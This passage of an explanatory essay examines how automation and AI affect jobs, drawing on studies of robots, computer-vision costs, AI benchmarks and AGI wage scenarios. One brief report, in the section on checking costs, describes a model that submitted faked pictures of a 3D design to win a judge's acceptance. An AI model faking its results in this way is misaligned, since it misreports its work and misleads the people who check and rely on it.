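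One study gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's main estimates, the engineering alone costs almost $1.8 million at the start and $240,000 a year afterwards. Even the cheapest version, which assumes free data and computing, costs $165,000 at the start and $123,000 a year afterwards.

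Most employers, like the bakery, would not save money by automating vision tasks. Svanberg and colleagues found that 36% of jobs in American businesses outside farming included at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% included one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of what these businesses spent on labour, and only 23% of that spending was on tasks worth automating. Where wages are much lower, as in Cambodian garment factories, automation saves money even less often.

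When automation becomes worthwhile depends on how fast costs fall, which exposure scores don't measure. In Svanberg and colleagues' simulations, half of the exposed vision work is worth automating by 2026 if costs halve every year. If costs fall by 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042.

The number of employers that can share a system matters even more. If one system could do a task for every employer in the country, 88% of the exposed work would be worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon, because firms guard their data and similar tasks can need different systems. For example, software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images. But companies already sell the same language model to millions of customers, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to the cost of automating office work.

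### How much labour each task saves

Employers can also automate only part of a task, an option added in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may buy a system for the easy cases and keep people for the hard ones.

The labour saved depends on how complicated the task is. In the model, a small system that sorts items into two categories, such as sound and defective, saves 80% of the labour, while one that chooses among 500 categories saves only 35%. Larger systems raise these savings to 91% and 75%.

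If each firm had to build its own system, the vision work worth automating would account for only 10.8% of the pay for exposed vision work, and most of that automation would be partial. The earlier study estimated this share at 23% for the same number of tasks, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation often lasts instead of leading to full automation. Their results support this only for systems that one firm builds for itself. In their model, a single system serving the whole economy fully automates 95.8% of the exposed work.

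### Displacement, demand and new tasks

Once firms have installed the machines, the effect on jobs depends on how sales change. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a machine or a person. When machines take over more tasks, a firm needs fewer people for each unit it produces, which is called the displacement effect.

Automation also lowers costs, which leaves people with more to spend across the economy and so raises demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. The automated industry's product also becomes cheaper relative to other goods, so the industry takes customers from other industries. In their wider work on automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo add a new-task effect, the demand for people to do work that did not exist before, such as programming robots.

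For a single occupation, a simplified formula is:

Jobs after / jobs before = (1 − s) × (1 + g) + n

An exposure score sets an upper limit on the share of labour that machines save on each unit of output. It does not measure how much output will grow because of lower costs, or how much new work will appear relative to the original number of jobs.

Even when machines replace most of the labour in a task, employment can rise if output grows enough. The economist James Bessen found that in the nineteenth century machines eliminated about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States. A weaver could therefore make about 50 times as much cloth in an hour, but output grew more than 50-fold, so the number of factory weavers rose. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned very few clothes, and they bought far more as the price fell.

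By the middle of the twentieth century, most Americans had plenty of clothes. Machines kept improving, but cheaper cloth no longer increased sales much, and textile employment fell. Weaving was highly exposed to automation both before and after this change in demand.

Bessen also argued that rising incomes move jobs between industries. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, richer households may not want more cars or fridges, but they tend to want more health care. Automation in a car factory can therefore create jobs in a hospital, though not necessarily for the same people.

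The evidence on new tasks is less direct. David Autor and three co-authors found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, although a new title can describe fairly old work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks offset almost all displacement in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but only half of it between 1987 and 2017, when displacement reduced demand for labour by about 0.7% a year. They inferred both effects from changes in workers' share of each industry's income, so the figures are rough, but they are a reason not to assume that new tasks will always appear fast enough to offset displacement.

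### The same exposure with two outcomes

In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers, AI could do or speed up 50% of the work. Employers adopt it for 40% of that work, where it saves half the labour. The labour needed for each unit of output falls by 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). After paying for the software, firms can cut their prices by 8%.

These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real occupation. The two columns differ only in how strongly customers respond to the lower price.

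| | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 50% | 50% |
| Labour per unit of output | −10% | −10% |
| Price | −8% | −8% |
| Extra sales for each 1% off the price | 0.5% | 2% |
| Output | +4% | +16% |
| Workers needed | 936 | 1,044 |

The occupation loses 64 jobs with the weak response (1,000 × 0.90 × 1.04 = 936) and gains 44 with the strong one. If the technology also created new work for 20 people, such as checking the software's answers, the loss would shrink to 44 and the gain would grow to 64.

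Technology that is only slightly cheaper than workers can eliminate more jobs than technology that is much cheaper. If the software costs nearly as much as the labour it saves, prices might fall by only 1%. Even customers who respond strongly to prices would then buy just 2% more, and the occupation would shrink to 918 workers. Economists call this "so-so automation" because it displaces workers without making anything much cheaper.

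The losses also grow quickly with adoption. If employers used the software for all the exposed work and it saved 90% of the labour that work required, each unit of output would need 45% less labour overall. Output would then have to rise by 82% to keep all 1,000 people in work.

### When fewer people want the job

A fall in the number of jobs need not leave anyone unemployed if the number of people who want them is also falling. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 workers leave each year and employers can find only 15 replacements. After five years, employers have 925 workers but need 936 even with the weak response, so they are short of staff although machines have taken over 64 jobs' worth of work.

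Employers sometimes buy machines because workers are already scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's faster adoption of robots largely to its faster ageing. Robots mostly do the work of middle-aged factory workers, so as these workers become scarce, their wages rise and robots become a better investment. In such cases, some of the decline in exposed jobs would have happened without the robots.

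Ordinary job turnover can also absorb gradual automation. Svanberg and colleagues note that about 11% of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, while employers created slightly more. Even if the cost of computer vision halved every year, automation would eliminate at most 6–8% of exposed vision work in any one year. This is reassuring for the country as a whole, but less so for a town whose main employer automates all at once.

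### What industrial robots did to jobs

Industrial robots are machines that work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for tasks such as welding, painting and packing. They have been in use long enough for economists to measure their effects on employment.

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots from the industries its people worked in before robots spread, and from how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Using European data helped to exclude causes specific to the United States, as foreign data had in the studies of Chinese imports.

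Over this period the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. In an area with that increase, the share of people with jobs fell by 0.39 percentage points relative to an area with no increase, and hourly wages fell by 0.77%. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. The most exposed areas had not already been declining before 1990, and the result held without Detroit, the most exposed area. The estimated reduction in local employment from Chinese imports was about two and a half times as large.

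As with Chinese imports, the local figure cannot simply be scaled up to the whole country. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to estimate that the country lost 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it relies on more assumptions, such as that a robot cuts costs by 30% and does the work of three people, although the two economists report that reasonable changes to these assumptions make little difference.

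"Robots and Jobs" also gives a scenario for 2015 to 2025. If the world's stock of robots quadrupled, the United States would add about five robots per thousand workers and its employment rate would be one percentage point lower. By 2024 the world's stock had nearly tripled, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most of the new robots were in Asia. The United States had added only about one per thousand workers, far fewer than the five in the scenario.

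*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) compared 14 industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. The price of a robot roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, and the number of robots per million hours worked rose from 0.58 to 1.48. The study found that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to economic growth. It found no significant effect on total hours worked, although some estimates were negative and close to significant, and it found some evidence that low-skilled people worked fewer hours. The published version (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that robots also lowered prices.

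They built a kind of exposure score, the share of an industry's hours in 1980 that went to occupations whose work robots could later do at least partly. The score strongly predicted which industries would install robots, but installing them did not clearly reduce total hours.

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, repeated the analysis with only manufacturing and mining, since industries such as education and construction had almost no robots. They still found no significant effect on employment. But the productivity gain halved, the wage effect turned from positive to negative, and the fall in prices was no longer significant. The price result weakens the argument that cheaper goods protected jobs.

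In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues combined data on 402 local labour markets with the careers of about a million workers from 1994 to 2014. They found that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, according to the review *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters, 2020). Robots accounted for 23% of the decline in German manufacturing employment, but growth in other sectors, particularly services, offset the loss.

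| Where and when | What the economists compared | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | 722 local labour markets | About six fewer jobs per robot locally, 3.3 nationally |
| 17 countries, 1993–2007 | 14 industries in each country | No significant change in total hours |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | 402 local labour markets and a million workers | Two fewer manufacturing jobs per robot, offset in other sectors |

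### How all three results can be true

The American and international comparisons are probably biased in opposite directions. A comparison of American towns leaves out most of the benefits that spread to the rest of the country, such as cheaper cars, so it makes robots look worse for employment than they are. A comparison of industries across countries can make them look better. If German carmakers install robots and win customers from Italian carmakers with fewer robots, the German firms may keep their workers while the Italian firms cut jobs. The comparison then links robots to steadier employment, even though they also caused the Italian job losses.

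Wolters describes a Spanish study in which manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10% within four years. When such firms' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, employment at their rivals fell by about 10%. In France, about 1% of manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Those firms also grew, but a 20-percentage-point increase in an industry's use of robots was associated with a 1.6% fall in its total employment.

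According to Graetz and Michaels, an industry that adopts robots employs more people if customers switch to its cheaper product more readily than firms replace workers with robots. Customers switch most readily when a foreign firm makes nearly the same product, so a country of successful exporters can adopt many robots and keep its factory jobs. It does this by taking customers from other countries, so the world as a whole cannot gain jobs this way.

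The German and American results differ mainly outside manufacturing. In the United States, robots also reduced employment in construction, shops and personal services, because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less. In Germany, services expanded, possibly because manufacturers mostly kept their existing workers, who went on spending.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of only 0.2 percentage points of the employment rate. A comparison of 17 countries could easily miss an effect that small, so the lack of a significant result does not mean that there was no effect.

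### Harm that exposure scores miss

Measures of exposure can also understate the harm. In Germany, workers in industries with many robots were more likely than others to stay employed, but firms created fewer jobs for young people starting work. Early signs of an effect from AI in the United States are similar.

Those who keep their jobs may earn less. Low- and medium-skilled Germans in industries with more robots took sizeable pay cuts, but mostly kept their jobs. In the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. When they extend the comparison to 2014, the fall in the employment rate shrinks to 0.25 points, but the fall in wages grows to 1.1%. They suggest that some of the jobs came back as pay fell.

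Pay can even fall in an occupation that is growing. If a technology takes over the part of a job that required expertise, more people can do what remains. Satellite navigation, for example, lets someone drive a taxi without knowing the streets. The number of drivers may rise, but experienced drivers lose the advantage their knowledge gave them.

Many of the people harmed are not in exposed jobs. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labour in an exposed area comes from local businesses that sell to residents. A hairdresser in Detroit, for example, would score low on any measure of what robots can do. Managers would score low too, but a Canadian study in Wolters's review found that firms with more robots employed fewer managers. The robots made products more consistent, so firms needed fewer people to supervise quality.

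Changing jobs is also harder for some workers than for others with the same exposure. James Bessen and colleagues followed about five million Dutch workers from 2000 to 2016 and examined what happened when their employers suddenly spent much more on automation. Both new and long-serving workers became more likely to leave, and early retirement rose by 24%. Recent hires usually found other work quickly, but those with at least three years at the firm spent more days unemployed and lost income.

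Job losses in one occupation can also hurt workers in safer ones. If 100 bookkeepers lose their jobs and 60 of them apply to be payroll clerks, the existing payroll clerks face more competition and perhaps lower pay, even if no machine can do their work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore warn that an occupation closely connected to heavily exposed ones may be at greater risk than its own exposure score suggests.

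## Whether the past record applies to AI

With earlier technologies, the cost of machines, growing demand and new tasks kept most exposed jobs from disappearing. Economists and computer scientists disagree about whether the same forces will protect jobs from AI, which can do far more of the mental work that earlier computers left to people.

### Why AI might follow the earlier pattern

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet and will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan illustrates this distinction with programming in his World Bank slides of the same title. The language model is the invention, the AI code editor is the product,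 and the people now making simple apps with it are early adopters.

Invention can be fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change before they get much out of a new tool. At first, factories that bought electric motors used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and they gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor, which often required a new building. Hospitals, banks and courts also have to satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such fields to lag decades behind what AI can do.

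Recent surveys fit this account. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and American workers, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. The executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. They thought AI had added 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years. Orrell also cites lower World Bank estimates, with 42.7% of firms in the United States and 23.4% of formal firms in India using AI. Surveys define "firm" and "use" differently, and a company counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its accounts department around AI or bought a few chatbot subscriptions.

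If the expected 0.6 points applied to the United States and demand did not grow, employers could do without about one million of their roughly 160 million workers each year. Ordinary layoffs and dismissals total about 20 times that one million.

The failure of earlier alarms also supports this view. Permanent mass unemployment did not follow the microchip, and employment grew in the South-East Asian industries that the ILO had thought most vulnerable. But the record contains fewer independent cases than the number of failed warnings suggests, because microelectronics, office computers and industrial robots are closely related technologies, and all of them mostly took over work that people could reduce to rules.

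*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. Motor vehicles also replaced horses gradually. The United States still had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, more than thirty years after the first cars, but only about 3 million in 1960. Slow early adoption gives governments time to prepare, but they can't use it to predict how many jobs will eventually remain.

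### Why AI might break it

Earlier computers needed rules to follow, so people kept the work that nobody could write rules for. Language models learn from examples instead. They can draft contracts, write software and answer complaints, so they compete with people in many of the jobs that workers displaced in the past, or their children, moved into.

AI might also take over the new tasks that technology creates. Suppose a technology eliminates 100 jobs and creates 80 in new kinds of programming. If machines can't do the new work, the net loss is 20 jobs. If AI can do three-quarters of it as soon as it appears, only 20 of the new jobs go to people and the net loss is 80. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks offset less displacement after 1987 than before, which suggests that this source of jobs was weakening even before language models.

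Speed is another consideration. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly work that freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agents worked from the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. A typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours.

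| Date | Best AI agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 新智元, and the November result comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the improvement by July came from how the testers ran the models. A second agent played a demanding client, opened the files and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Employers can do the same, so these gains also count as progress.

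METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

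Even forecasters who follow these tests closely have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The January forecast turned out close to METR's November figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

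AI is also speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Earlier technologies did not speed up their own development in this way. Looms did not help anyone design better looms, and although engineers used computers to design computer chips, people still did most of the research.

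### What the tests do and do not measure

The Remote Labor Index covers only part of freelance work, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers, still less of all workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelancing platform that supplied most of them. Each project also came with complete written instructions, whereas in many jobs working out what the client wants is a large part of the work.

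The time horizon covers even less of the labour market, because most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people METR times are new to the task, so a "two-hour" task might take an experienced employee much less time. Success on the tasks is also easy to check automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

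Statisticians trust the trend in AI time horizons more than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

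The results are lower on ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. For a success rate of 80%, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam acknowledges objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried six models on their own work and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

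Judgement is also improving, though from a lower level. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

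Like the 2013 automation scores, all these tests measure technical potential. They improve on those scores because testers watch a machine attempt the work instead of asking experts whether it could, and can repeat the test every few months. But the tests are no closer than the older scores to measuring employment.

### Scenarios in which machines can do everything

Some economists have asked what would happen to pay if AI could eventually do all human work. The best known is Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* appeared in the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, in December 2023. It describes three scenarios. In the first, automation continues at its traditional pace and wages keep rising. In the other two, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, arrives within 20 years or within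 five. In both, wages rise for a time and then collapse as AGI approaches.

Suppose a product requires equal amounts of ten tasks, and 100 people make it, ten on each task. If machines take over five of the tasks at almost no cost, 20 people can work on each remaining task and output doubles. If machines take over nine, all 100 people can work on the last one, and output rises to ten times its original level. Automation makes each worker more valuable in both cases because the product still requires people. Once machines can do the tenth task too, nobody will pay a worker more than the machine costs, and wages can fall very far.

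In a 2024 formal model, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ranked tasks by the computing power needed to perform them and assumed that machines would take over progressively harder tasks as computing became cheaper. In the model, wages can grow indefinitely if there are always harder tasks for people to move to, but they eventually collapse if machines can perform every task. Wages can begin to fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than firms can build the machines and buildings that make labour productive.

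Korinek's scenarios are conditional and are not forecasts, and the magazine's articles give their authors' own views. The five-year scenario has AGI arriving at the end of 2028, but he chose the dates to compare different speeds of progress and did not predict any of them. The IMF's 40% figure does not include any such scenario.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. It assumes that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that employers will find 23% of those worth automating in that time, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. It then multiplies that share by an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks. The 20% dates from early 2023, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision systems that each firm builds for itself. The calculation is a useful way to organise the question, but its result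 is out of date because both figures are probably much too low for language models that millions of customers share.

### Whether people would still do some work better or more cheaply

The dispute depends on how much work people will still do better or more cheaply than machines. Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu assume there will be plenty for decades, while Korinek, in his AGI scenarios, assumes there will eventually be none. Past technologies all left such work for people, so they are a reasonable guide to AI if the first assumption is right. If the second is right, they are no guide, because no earlier technology could do everything.

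Economists who doubt that work will run out often appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing earns $100 in drug research but could instead do a day of a receptionist's work. As long as computing is scarce, its owner will use it for drug research and leave the reception work to a person who is paid less than $100 a day. People can therefore keep some jobs even if machines are better at everything.

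The same example shows the weakness of the argument, which is that comparative advantage can guarantee people work but not pay they can live on. If computing becomes so plentiful that an hour of it earns only $10 in its next-best use, the receptionist must accept $10 a day or lose the job. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but eventually that work no longer paid for their feed. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on robots, people may keep some work after AGI, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero.

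Current prices give mixed evidence. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that, on a test of whether AI's code is good enough to add to real software projects, Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 a task at one of its cheaper settings. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns that in about seven minutes. But at the most expensive setting, the cost was $44.70 a task and the results were slightly worse than at the next setting down.

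Failed projects raise the cost of each acceptable result. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, the testers allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 for each project. If it had spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 16.1% of projects, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than the freelancers' average of $633. At November's success rate, the same budget would bring the cost down to about $360. AI would then be cheaper than the average freelancer but still more expensive than the typical one, because half of the projects cost $200 or less. These figures are upper limits on the model's spending, since it may not use its whole budget, but they exclude the cost of checking which results are acceptable.

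That cost is mostly human labour for now. 新智元 reports that when the organisers tried using AI as the judge, it overrated one model's success nearly threefold. One model had submitted faked pictures of a 3D design, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the design itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising and checking AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. This is a plausible source of new work while AI judges are this unreliable, but it is also an obvious target for automation by AI companies.

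Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Chess programs have beaten the best players for about 20 years, yet audiences still prefer to watch humans. Nobody knows how many jobs this kind of preference could support. Much physical work will also stay with people until somebody builds a robot that can do it cheaply, as the history of the sewing robot shows. The premise behind the AGI scenarios is therefore false today. The past effects of looms and microchips on employment can't show how long it will stay false, because that depends on how the technology develops.

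### How soon official figures would show a fast change

If AI did begin to displace workers quickly, the institutions' exposure figures would be among the last to show it. The IMF's 40% figure would not change, because it depends on a ranking of occupations. The ILO revised its index after two years. At the current rate, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, grows about a hundredfold in two years. The task lists behind the exposure figures do change. Lund and colleagues counted twelve quarterly updates to the American occupational database since 2023, in which officials added, dropped or re-rated tasks. Researchers who reuse the 2023 scores miss these changes, and even an updated list of current tasks cannot include work that AI has yet to create.

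Employment statistics come out faster, but the most detailed ones are still slow. The American figures for individual occupations describe one month of the year and are published about a year later. Many poor countries run labour force surveys only every few years, so the ILO fills the gaps in its world totals with estimates. Call centre workers in such a country could lose their jobs well before a survey recorded the losses.

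| Indicator, United States | How often it appears | Sign of fast displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Online job advertisements | Daily or weekly | Fewer openings for beginners, then for senior staff |
| Payroll records | Monthly | Falling employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs |
| Household survey | Monthly | Rising unemployment among people who left exposed jobs |
| Output per hour | Quarterly | Much faster growth without a boom in demand |
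| Employment by occupation | Yearly, about a year late | Declines across many white-collar occupations at once |

Job advertisements should change before employment does, since a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) used 34.8 million advertisements to look for an effect of AI agents. The study measured how closely each listed company's share price moved with the weekly amount of text and code that agents processed, as a sign of how much investors thought agents mattered to the company. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs. General AI use had no significant relationship with advertisements once Tsyvinski controlled for the use of agents.

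That last result matters for the argument about the past because most of the reassuring studies cover years when workers used chatbots to help with their tasks, and agents that finish whole assignments are newer. But share prices are an indirect measure, and investors may have linked agents with companies that were about to hire less for other reasons. Job advertisements don't measure employment directly either, since firms may post fewer when fewer people quit.

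Freelance platforms could show AI's effects on work even earlier, because clients can switch to AI from one project to the next. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, projects related to AI had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit from good news about AI and work, and the size of projects does not show whether the number of freelancers finding work rose or fell.

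Output per hour would be the best check on whether a fall in hiring was part of a much larger displacement of workers by machines. If machines replaced a tenth of all workers in a year and the economy still produced as much as before, output per hour would rise by about 11%, compared with the usual 1–3% in the United States. A recession would also cut hiring, but without such a jump. According to Orrell, Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has so far found no acceleration in American productivity growth after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Displacement confined to clerks or programmers could be too small to show up in this figure, so the payroll records of experienced workers would be a better check for it. Through June 2026, employment of experienced workers was still growing in the American occupations most exposed to AI.
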